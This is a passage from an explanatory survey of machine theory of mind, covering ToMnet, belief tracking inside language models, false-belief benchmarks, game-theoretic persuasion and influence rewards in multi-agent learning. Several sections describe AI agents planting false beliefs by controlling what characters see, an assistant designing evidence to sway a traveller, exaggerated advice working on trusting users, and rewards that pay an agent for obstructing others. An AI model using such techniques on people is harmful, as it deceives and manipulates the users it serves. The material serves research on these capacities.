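ToMnet consists of three neural networks. The character net takes an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a list of numbers describing what sort of agent it is. The mental state net takes that list and the current episode so far, and produces a second list describing the agent's present state. The prediction net takes both lists and the current layout of the grid, and outputs the probability of each next move, which object the agent will eventually take, and where it will spend its time. The three networks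 learn together from prediction errors. In the basic version, the training data includes no labels for what any agent wants or believes.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a grid version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. An agent sees its favourite object, a blue square, but has to visit a star before collecting it. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places, but the agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. If the swap happens in view, the agent usually doesn't go back to the old location. If it happens out of view, the agent does go back there.

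ToMnet receives the whole grid as input, so it has to separate what the agent can see from what it can't. It correctly predicted that agents would return to the old location after a swap they had not seen, although it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them. The results were qualitatively the same when the training episodes contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than to ToMnet's design, which they call very straightforward. In their view, a network can learn this much by observing competent agents that see only part of the grid.

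### What language models do instead

Much of the text that language models learn from is about people who are mistaken, ignorant or lying. A model might answer questions about what these people believe by using associations between words, or it might develop an internal record of who believes what. Either method could produce correct answers, so researchers have started to alter the models' internal activity and watch how the answers change.

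Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They wrote short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. Their evidence points to a procedure with two steps:

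1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for the character and the container alongside the drink. A question about Carla and her container leads it back to the matching drink, but at this stage it retrieves only the mark "second".
2. The model uses that mark to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another. The answer to the original story was "coffee". The other story used different drinks in a different order, and its answer was "tea". Copying activity from the model's middle layers changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This is the expected result if the copied activity means "the first drink" and the model then looks up the first drink in the original story. Copying from later layers produced "tea",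 because by then the model had already retrieved the word. When a story specified that one character could see the other, the model did a further lookup that added the observed character's actions to the observer's beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps beliefs apart from facts. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a capable model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. They found that the models represent a colour in a part of their internal activity that does not mark it as belief or fact. Altering this part changed answers about reality about as much as answers about belief. A separate mechanism, active at the point of the question, selects whether to report the belief or the fact. This held in three families of open models with about 7 billion parameters.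 The 3-billion-parameter models they tested could not do the task reliably.

These models also inferred beliefs that the text did not state. For example, if Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see it repainted red, the model had to infer that she thought it was blue. Changing whom the character had seen changed the answer in 99% of cases.

This is good evidence against the view that language models only match surface patterns when they answer such questions. But it covers only part of what a belief does. Baker and colleagues (2017) describe beliefs as resulting from what a person perceives and from what they already believed, and as causing their actions. The language-model experiments deal mostly with how perception leads to belief. Experimenters give the model a story that spells out who saw what, then ask it what a character believes. Steele and colleagues note that they did not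 test whether a model can use a belief to predict an action. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain how it succeeds but not how often. The next section covers behavioural tests, which measure how often models succeed.

### When the other is biased, ill-informed or strategic

People are not always rational, and inverse planning can go badly wrong when they aren't. Suppose the walker always keeps to the left-hand wall, and so steps left with probability 0.8 whether heading for A or B. Left steps are then not evidence about the goal, and belief in A should stay at 0.5. An observer who still assumes that a walker heading for B steps left with probability 0.3 would be 88% sure of A after two left steps and 98% sure after four, so more evidence makes the error worse. The observer could add wall-following to its list of explanations,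 but only if someone had thought of that possibility.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that networks that learn to map behaviour directly to mental states can pick up irrational tendencies without anyone describing them. Similarly, ToMnet sorted a group of agents that could see but had no memory into two types that the researchers had not known about. One type explored by following the wall on its left, and the other followed the wall on its right. But such models depend on the examples they are trained on. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on one population of agents, it predicted agents from other populations less well.

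Inverse planning matches human judgements well, but this doesn't show that the judgements are right. The 2017 study compared its models only on scenarios that a rational agent could have produced, which excluded five of the original 78. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be rational even where they are not, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice seem so surprising. An assistant that judged travellers by inverse planning could agree with human observers and share their mistakes.

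An observer can make a different error by overlooking what a person doesn't know. If the student takes the bus because the taxi message never arrived, an observer who assumes that everyone has read it will conclude that the student prefers the bus. In the food-truck results, the model that assumed full knowledge failed completely at inferring beliefs. It also did worse at inferring desires, because it had to explain every mistaken trip as a preference or noise.

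A strategic person may act to mislead. A walker who wants to reach B unnoticed can take two steps left first, which makes the observer 88% sure the goal is A. The observer then has to see two steps right before thinking B more likely. An observer who reasons one level deeper can allow for this trick, but a walker who reasons deeper still can exploit that. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that any agent with a fixed number of levels may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Removing the limit doesn't help, because an optimal agent would have to model the other's model of itself, and this circularity makes a complete solution impossible. The problem matters more in mixed-motive games, such as the dispute over whose village the taxi visits first, than in coordination games, where both sides usually gain from being understood.

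### Predicting behaviour without attributing beliefs

A simple rule could explain much of ToMnet's success on the false-belief test: changes far away from an agent have little effect on what it does next. Someone could use that rule to predict the agents without considering what they believe. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a version called ToMnet-N. It predicted routes accurately, but apparently by recognising patterns from its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. The original ToMnet did not need such examples, which counts against simple memorisation but does not rule out the rule about distance.

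Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the basic ToMnet cannot report what an agent believes. To add this ability, they trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. This method needs a supply of honest reports about beliefs, which is rarely available for people. The reports also had no effect on the agents' behaviour, so ToMnet was learning to predict a second output rather than the cause of their behaviour.

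ToMnet's blind agents show most clearly that a model can predict an agent's behaviour without inferring its preferences. Each agent had a preferred object, in the sense that training rewarded it most for that one, but it could not see the grid and so could not steer towards the object. ToMnet learned that such agents keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, but it learned nothing about which object they preferred, because their movements did not reveal it.

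At the station, one student walks to the bus because the salesman seems likely to leave, and another because the bus stops outside their house. An observer can correctly predict that both will take the bus without knowing their reasons. But news that the salesman has confirmed would probably bring back only the first student. The prediction doesn't reveal this difference, whereas attributing doubt to the first student does. A network that had watched many travellers receive such news might also learn to tell the two apart without representing doubt as such, for instance from doubters' repeated glances at the salesman.

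## Whether language models understand other minds: the tests

Psychologists often use a false-belief task to test whether a child can attribute beliefs to others. The task is a short story in which a character is wrong about something the child knows. The Sally-Anne test is one version. In another, a container's label doesn't match its contents. Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, used the following item to test language models.

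In one test, a language model reads a story about a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then has to complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. The right answer is "popcorn", which checks that the model has followed the story. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say what her new bag is full of. The right answer is "chocolate", because that is what Sam believes.

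The story needs a false belief because, if the label said "popcorn", a child could answer correctly about Sam's belief just by reporting what is in the bag. With the wrong label, that method gives the wrong answer. A child who answers "chocolate" has set aside their own knowledge and worked out what Sam has reason to believe. Children begin to do this between about four and six, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Psychologists could also assume that a four-year-old had not read hundreds of similar stories, which isn't a safe assumption about a language model.

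### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The dispute began in February 2023, when *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported results on 40 false-belief tasks. The May 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which Kosinski compared to children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the models had picked up the ability as a by-product of learning language.

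The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He gave GPT-3.5, the best performer in Kosinski's study, eight altered stories. Half were versions of the popcorn bag story, and half were versions of a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. In the original cat story, John should think the cat is still in the basket.

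| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
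| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it is in the old one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. GPT-3.5's answers could also depend on spacing. After the story about the transparent bag, it correctly filled in "popcorn" as the snack Sam loves eating. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate", apparently because the prompt contained a double space.

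Kosinski then made the tasks much stricter. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task consists of eight stories: the false-belief story, three versions in which the character knows the truth, and a copy of each with the contents and label swapped. To solve one task, a model has to complete 16 sentences correctly. Choosing between the two words at random would succeed about once in 65,000 times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which again matched six-year-olds. GPT-4 also passed a story much like one that GPT-3.5 had failed in Ullman's tests, in which a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag.

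In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. Both people and models scored almost perfectly on false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4, which the researchers tested in April 2023, was better than people at understanding irony and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Its low score came more from reluctance to commit to an answer than from an inability to infer what Lisa knew.

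Meta's Llama 2 beat people on the faux pas test because it usually answered that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, which is always the right answer in the original test. It gave much the same answers when a story implied that the speaker did know as when the story gave no clue.

Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 people on altered false-belief stories like Ullman's, and they failed half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed these changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. A model's failure on them is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks theory of mind than it first appeared, at least until researchers know why people fail.

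Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested why models do so badly when the container is transparent. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 each of 14 stories 20 times, and it answered correctly only 20% of the time. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" made no difference. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story added that the character looks at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it also said that she recognises what is inside. When the story said instead that she recognises what the label says, accuracy was only 27%. GPT-4 could use the character's knowledge once the story stated it, but usually failed to infer it from what she could see. Pi and colleagues describe this as a failure of common sense, but it still counts against the model, because working out what people know from what they can see is a large part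 of theory of mind.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 58 papers and found that most early research on theory of mind in AI used false-belief tests. The travel assistant at the station needs to act on what it infers about the student, not just pass such a test.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they can infer about what other people know. The researchers wrote two-sentence stories with the help of language models and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a tube of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and heads for the till. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each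 question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does the character know? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% indicate a consistent mistake. The models seem to have judged the characters by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox but doesn't know that there is a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning left out what the neighbour knew.

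When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. The model could evidently use this information but often didn't without the reminder. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy on judgement to only 42%. The word "reasonable" may explain some of the judgement errors, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly whatever Mary knows, but it can't explain the errors about what she will do.

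SimpleToM still tests only a model's answers to questions. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they don't test whether a model adapts its own behaviour to a new partner. They distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (responding well to what they do). Testers can usually assume that people who predict correctly will also act on their prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption fails for language models.

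They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best response to its partner. Over *T* rounds,

regret = Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*), for *t* = 1 to *T*

where *r\*ₜ* is the reward from the best response in round *t* and *rₜ* is the reward the player actually got.

In the researchers' simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper earns 1 per round. A player who mixes the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best possible score, so its regret is 1 per round. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. Acting on its own predictions would have cut this to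 0.05. Even when the researchers told the later Llama 3 what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.24.

Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly is a sound strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern. Some researchers think AI agents should aim for this kind of safety, and Riemer and colleagues agree that it makes sense when every party is a well-designed AI system. But they reply that language models mostly deal with people, who rarely play optimally. Such caution also seems hard to justify against an opponent who has played rock 50 times in a row.

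A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. Its regret against the one-move opponent was only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of the moves when asked. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent whose play depended on the model's own moves. A simple program that counted past moves had a regret of 0.08 against the one-move opponent, better than any of the Llama models, without representing the opponent's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent can adapt without an explicit model of its partner, and think the distinction has little practical importance. That is sensible if the aim is to choose a good assistant, but a low regret can't show whether influence depends on understanding.

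### Producing beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model has to make a character hold a given belief by controlling only what the character sees, without telling the character anything.

In a simple task, the agent must get Olivia to the cafeteria and a laptop to reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The agent can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. If she saw it, the plan would fail.

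The agent can move itself, characters and objects between rooms, put objects into closed containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as the laptop's charge. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the laptop is in reception. The researchers built 120 goals with one to three components each, and set each goal in five places: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. This gave 600 tasks, 160 with only true beliefs and 440 with at least one false belief. The agent succeeded at a task only if it met every part of the goal at the same time.

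Six models attempted all the tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been met. To pass a story, a model had to answer every question about it correctly.

| | True beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
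| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. GPT-5 was the only model to beat people at producing false beliefs. The people had all passed two practice tasks, but they were online workers with one attempt at each task, and more motivated or expert people might do better. They used a click-and-drag display because an earlier group had done badly with a text version closer to the one the models used.

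The two Haiku models did about as well as people at giving characters true beliefs but almost never gave them false ones. The false-belief tasks are the better test of theory of mind. Slater and colleagues argue that the true-belief tasks also require it, because the agent has to make sure that characters see the right events. But everyone starts in the same room, so an agent may often succeed by keeping the characters together while it moves things, without considering what anyone believes.

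Sonnet, Opus and Gemini were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at producing them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It produced the required beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers were a poor guide to whether it could produce the beliefs. Slater and colleagues suggest that companies' growing emphasis on training models to act as agents may have made agentic tasks easier for the models, but did not test this.

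Success rates fell as goals gained more components. GPT-5 solved only 60% to 70% of the false-belief tasks with three components, and about the same share of extra tasks with four or five. Beliefs about beliefs were no harder than simple beliefs for the newer models. The stronger models' scores also varied more between settings than people's did, which Slater and colleagues take as a sign that the models may rely more on associations between words. This evidence is fairly weak, because each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks and chance alone could produce about as much variation as they found.

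The task makes influence easier than it would be with real people at a railway station. Characters go wherever the agent sends them, have no aims of their own and believe only what they have observed. Their beliefs follow rules so simple that the test's software can track them automatically. GPT-5's score is good evidence that it can plan around what others have and haven't seen, but gives little evidence of whether it could predict what a tired stranger would conclude from an unexpected message.

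Models have done much worse in some other tests that require action. *EnactToM*, a benchmark published in May 2026, puts agents in simulated physical settings where they have to coordinate. On its hard tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro answered 63% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 7% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% and 5%. None of the seven frontier models in the study could complete any hard task reliably over three attempts. These results confirm that correct answers about beliefs don't guarantee success, but they don't identify why the models failed, because an agent that understands its partners perfectly may still plan badly.

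### What a pass establishes

The simplest objection to a high score is that the model saw the answers in training. Kosinski's 2023 models are unlikely to have seen his exact stories, because a research assistant wrote the originals in August 2021 and the models' training data ended the following month. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the published ones. But a story with new names and objects can still have a familiar plot. GPT-3.5 seems to have answered the question about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, by relying on a learned pattern that characters in such stories look in the wrong place.

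Kosinski's true-belief stories guard against that shortcut, because a model that always predicts a false belief will fail them, but they can't rule out every alternative. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter about Kosinski's study, recommends testing simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and gradually building a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals. By that standard, a single benchmark score is never enough to show that a model understands other minds. Results also vary a good deal with the test. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 types of task and found very uneven performance.

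Sensitivity to wording is harder to interpret. People also fail some altered stories, and GPT-4 no longer scored poorly on the faux pas test when the researchers rephrased the question. A wrong answer to an unusual wording may therefore not mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. But a double space doesn't affect what Sam can see, so if adding one changes a model's answer, the original correct answer was not very reliable. An assistant that relied on such answers might treat two identical travellers differently.

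Passing a well-controlled set of stories shows that a model can keep what a character believes separate from the facts, at least when the text supplies enough information about both. The model may do this with a more general ability that isn't specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond similarly to a false belief and an outdated photograph, although they may not be the only ones involved in handling beliefs.

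The correct answers could still reflect a general method for noticing outdated information rather than luck, and such a method could serve an assistant well if it applied the method reliably to people. But a person, unlike a photograph, acts on what they believe. Mary pays for the crisps because she thinks they are fine. A model that treated beliefs only as outdated records would still need a way to predict the action from the record, and many of the models in *SimpleToM* failed at that step.

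## How an agent chooses signals and actions that move others

An assistant that knows why a student is hesitating still has to decide what to write. Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s, asking what an informed speaker can achieve when the listener knows that their interests differ. Reinforcement learning researchers have instead rewarded agents for changing what others do, often without modelling anyone's beliefs.

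### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and that the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of it a rational listener can believe. In their model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

*Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the model with a manager and shareholders. Suppose the right amount to invest in a project is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 million. Only the manager knows the amount, but the shareholders decide how much to invest. They want to invest the right amount, while the manager, who likes running a bigger firm, wants to invest £100,000 more. If £1 million is scaled to 1, the manager's bias is 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference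 between the actual investment and the one it wants.

Exact honesty can't last here, because if the shareholders believed every figure, a manager who knew the right amount was £500,000 would say £600,000. Shareholders who expected this would subtract £100,000, and the manager would then have a reason to add more.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the manager says only whether the amount is "low" or "high", with the cut at *x*. The shareholders respond with the middle of the range they have heard, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". A manager exactly at the cut must have no preference between the two messages, so the investment that this manager wants has to lie halfway between the two responses:

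*x* + 0.1 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

The solution is *x* = 0.3. "Low" leads to an investment of £150,000 and "high" to £650,000. A manager who knows that the right amount is £250,000 would like £350,000, which is closer to £150,000 than to £650,000, and so truthfully says "low".

Three messages won't work with this bias. The same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.01 there can be up to seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the manager can't credibly convey anything.

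The manager loses from this as well. With two messages, the manager's average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the manager always told the exact truth and the shareholders believed it. The manager would therefore gain from a binding promise to be honest, but has no way to make one.

In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) points out that the listener could always end up ignoring everything the speaker says, and that no better outcome is possible when their interests are completely opposed. But the two sides share some interest more often than one might think. In one example, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either of them. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer chooses. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two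 thirds. A booking assistant that earned the same commission on every hotel would be in a similar position.

Most real communication isn't pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and settings where people can withhold information but can't lie at the other. The station assistant is somewhere in between, because the student can walk over and ask whether the salesman has confirmed.

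Language models reveal more information than the manager in the theory. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the sender's role to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The researchers also scored the messages from 0 to 1 for how informative they were, excluding one model that often broke the required format. At a bias of 0.12, the remaining models averaged about 0.82, while the most informative messages the theory allows would score 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

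Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. That is true of their simulated receiver, which learned from many messages to subtract the bias. But a person who took the number at face value would do exactly what the sender wanted, so exaggeration could be effective on trusting users.

When the models were also told how many intervals the theory allows, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. Some models can evidently work out the strategic answer but don't use it without a hint. Similarly, many models in *SimpleToM* correctly identified what a character believed but didn't use that belief to predict what the character would do.

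### Choosing which evidence to produce

A speaker who can make a binding promise has more power. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and witnesses to call, and must then report the full result honestly.

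If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

| Out of 100 defendants | No evidence | Full disclosure | Prosecutor's best investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
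| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and reasons correctly. But the verdicts are right no more often than if the judge had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, because the judge convicts one innocent person for every guilty one.

The same method would work at the station. The student waits for the taxi only if the salesman is at least two thirds likely to stay. If the salesman has already decided and the student thinks there is a 50% chance he will stay, an assistant that always reported the truth would get the student to wait half the time. The assistant could instead run a check that comes back positive whenever the salesman is staying and half the time when he isn't. After a positive result, the student would think the chance was exactly two thirds, so the student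 would wait 75% of the time. The student would gain nothing on average, because a two-thirds chance of a taxi worth 3 is worth the same as the bus.

This kind of influence passes all three tests in the section on manipulation. It changes only beliefs, it does so through the target's judgement, and it still works when disclosed, because the target knows about it from the start. Persuasion can therefore be entirely rational and still leave the target no better off.

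Persuasion also depends heavily on knowing the listener. If the judge needed to be 60% sure, the prosecutor's carefully balanced investigation would produce no convictions. A prosecutor who knew this could win 50 convictions by incriminating fewer innocent people. The prosecutor needs to know what the judge already believes and how sure the judge must be to convict, but doesn't need a detailed picture of the judge's mind.

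The scheme would fail if the prosecutor could secretly rerun a test or hide an unwelcome result. Wolitzky writes that the ability to commit in advance distinguishes this scheme from cheap talk, and notes that assuming such commitment is often unrealistic. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their study because a language model giving advice has usually seen the facts before it decides what to say. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies Bayesian persuasion to language models, but points out that in ordinary language, wording can also shape beliefs or preferences.

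### Rewarding influence itself

An agent can also learn to influence others without any theory of what they know or want. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents an extra reward whenever their actions changed what other agents did.

The method compares what happened with what might have happened. After agent *k* acts, it considers the other actions it could have taken and calculates how agent *j* would have responded to each. Averaging these responses, weighted by how likely *k* was to take each action, gives *j*'s behaviour with *k*'s actual choice left out. The influence reward is the distance between this average and *j*'s response to what *k* really did, added up over all the other agents:

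influence of *k* = Σ*ⱼ* D[ p(*aⱼ* | *aₖ*) ‖ p(*aⱼ*) ]

Here p(*aⱼ* | *aₖ*) is the probability of each action by *j* given *k*'s actual choice, and p(*aⱼ*) is the average of that probability over *k*'s possible choices. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose *k* moves or stays still with equal probability. If *k* moves, *j* heads north with probability 0.9, and if *k* stays still, with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6. When *k* moves, its influence reward is

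0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

If *j* ignored *k*, both probabilities would be the same and the reward would be zero.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents, where each agent earns a point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone gives up time to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. Every agent does better if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave the cooperating to the others. The table shows the group's total reward with the best settings they found for each method.

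| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence reward beat standard learning in both games, but none beat the earlier method in both. Unlike the influence reward, the earlier method required agents to see each other's rewards.

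In one Cleanup game, the influencer learned to move only when going after an apple. Agents with a different view could therefore tell from its movement that an apple was nearby. Nobody had designed this signal. It influenced the other agents because they had learned that it was worth following.

The version with messages gave agents a set of symbols with no built-in meaning. Agents rewarded only for collecting apples made almost no use of them, as one might expect of cheap talk between agents with conflicting interests. Agents with the influence reward learned to use them, and those that were influenced more often tended to collect more apples (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to help the listener, because a listener that learns only from the apples it collects will ignore useless symbols. They accept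 that this may depend on repeated contact, since a listener that meets a speaker only once has no chance to learn that the speaker lies.

In the first two versions, an agent needed access to the others' policies to calculate influence. In the third, it learned to predict their next actions by watching them. These predictions don't have to model what the others believe, so an agent can influence them with little understanding of their minds.

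The main objection is that the reward does not depend on whether the influence is welcome. Suppose *k* steps into a narrow corridor half the time. Agent *j* walks ahead with probability 0.95 if the way is clear and 0.05 if *k* is blocking it. Blocking the corridor earns *k* a reward of about 0.49, more than twice as much as the helpful signal in the earlier example. Stepping aside also earns 0.49, because the formula measures only how much *j*'s behaviour changes. The games also include a beam that takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from any agent it hits. If fear of the beam changed another agent's next move, that would count as influence too.

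Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. In their simple test, one agent could free another from a box or just eat apples. Standard agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of runs. But freeing the other agent was by far the best way to affect its behaviour there. An agent that already had company might have influenced it just as well by getting in its way. They also mention an earlier attempt to design a video-game opponent by rewarding influence over the player's future position, which produced agents that simply stayed close to the player.

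Later work has changed what the reward measures. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) measures how an action affects another agent's expected reward, which would distinguish blocking the corridor from stepping aside. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead has agents seek control over their own future, and lets the designer choose whether an agent should also protect others' control over theirs.

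### Shaping what others learn

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can influence what the partner learns as well as what it does next. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the partner is not an opponent.

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *LOQA* (2024), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so in a single round each player does best to defect, whatever the other does.

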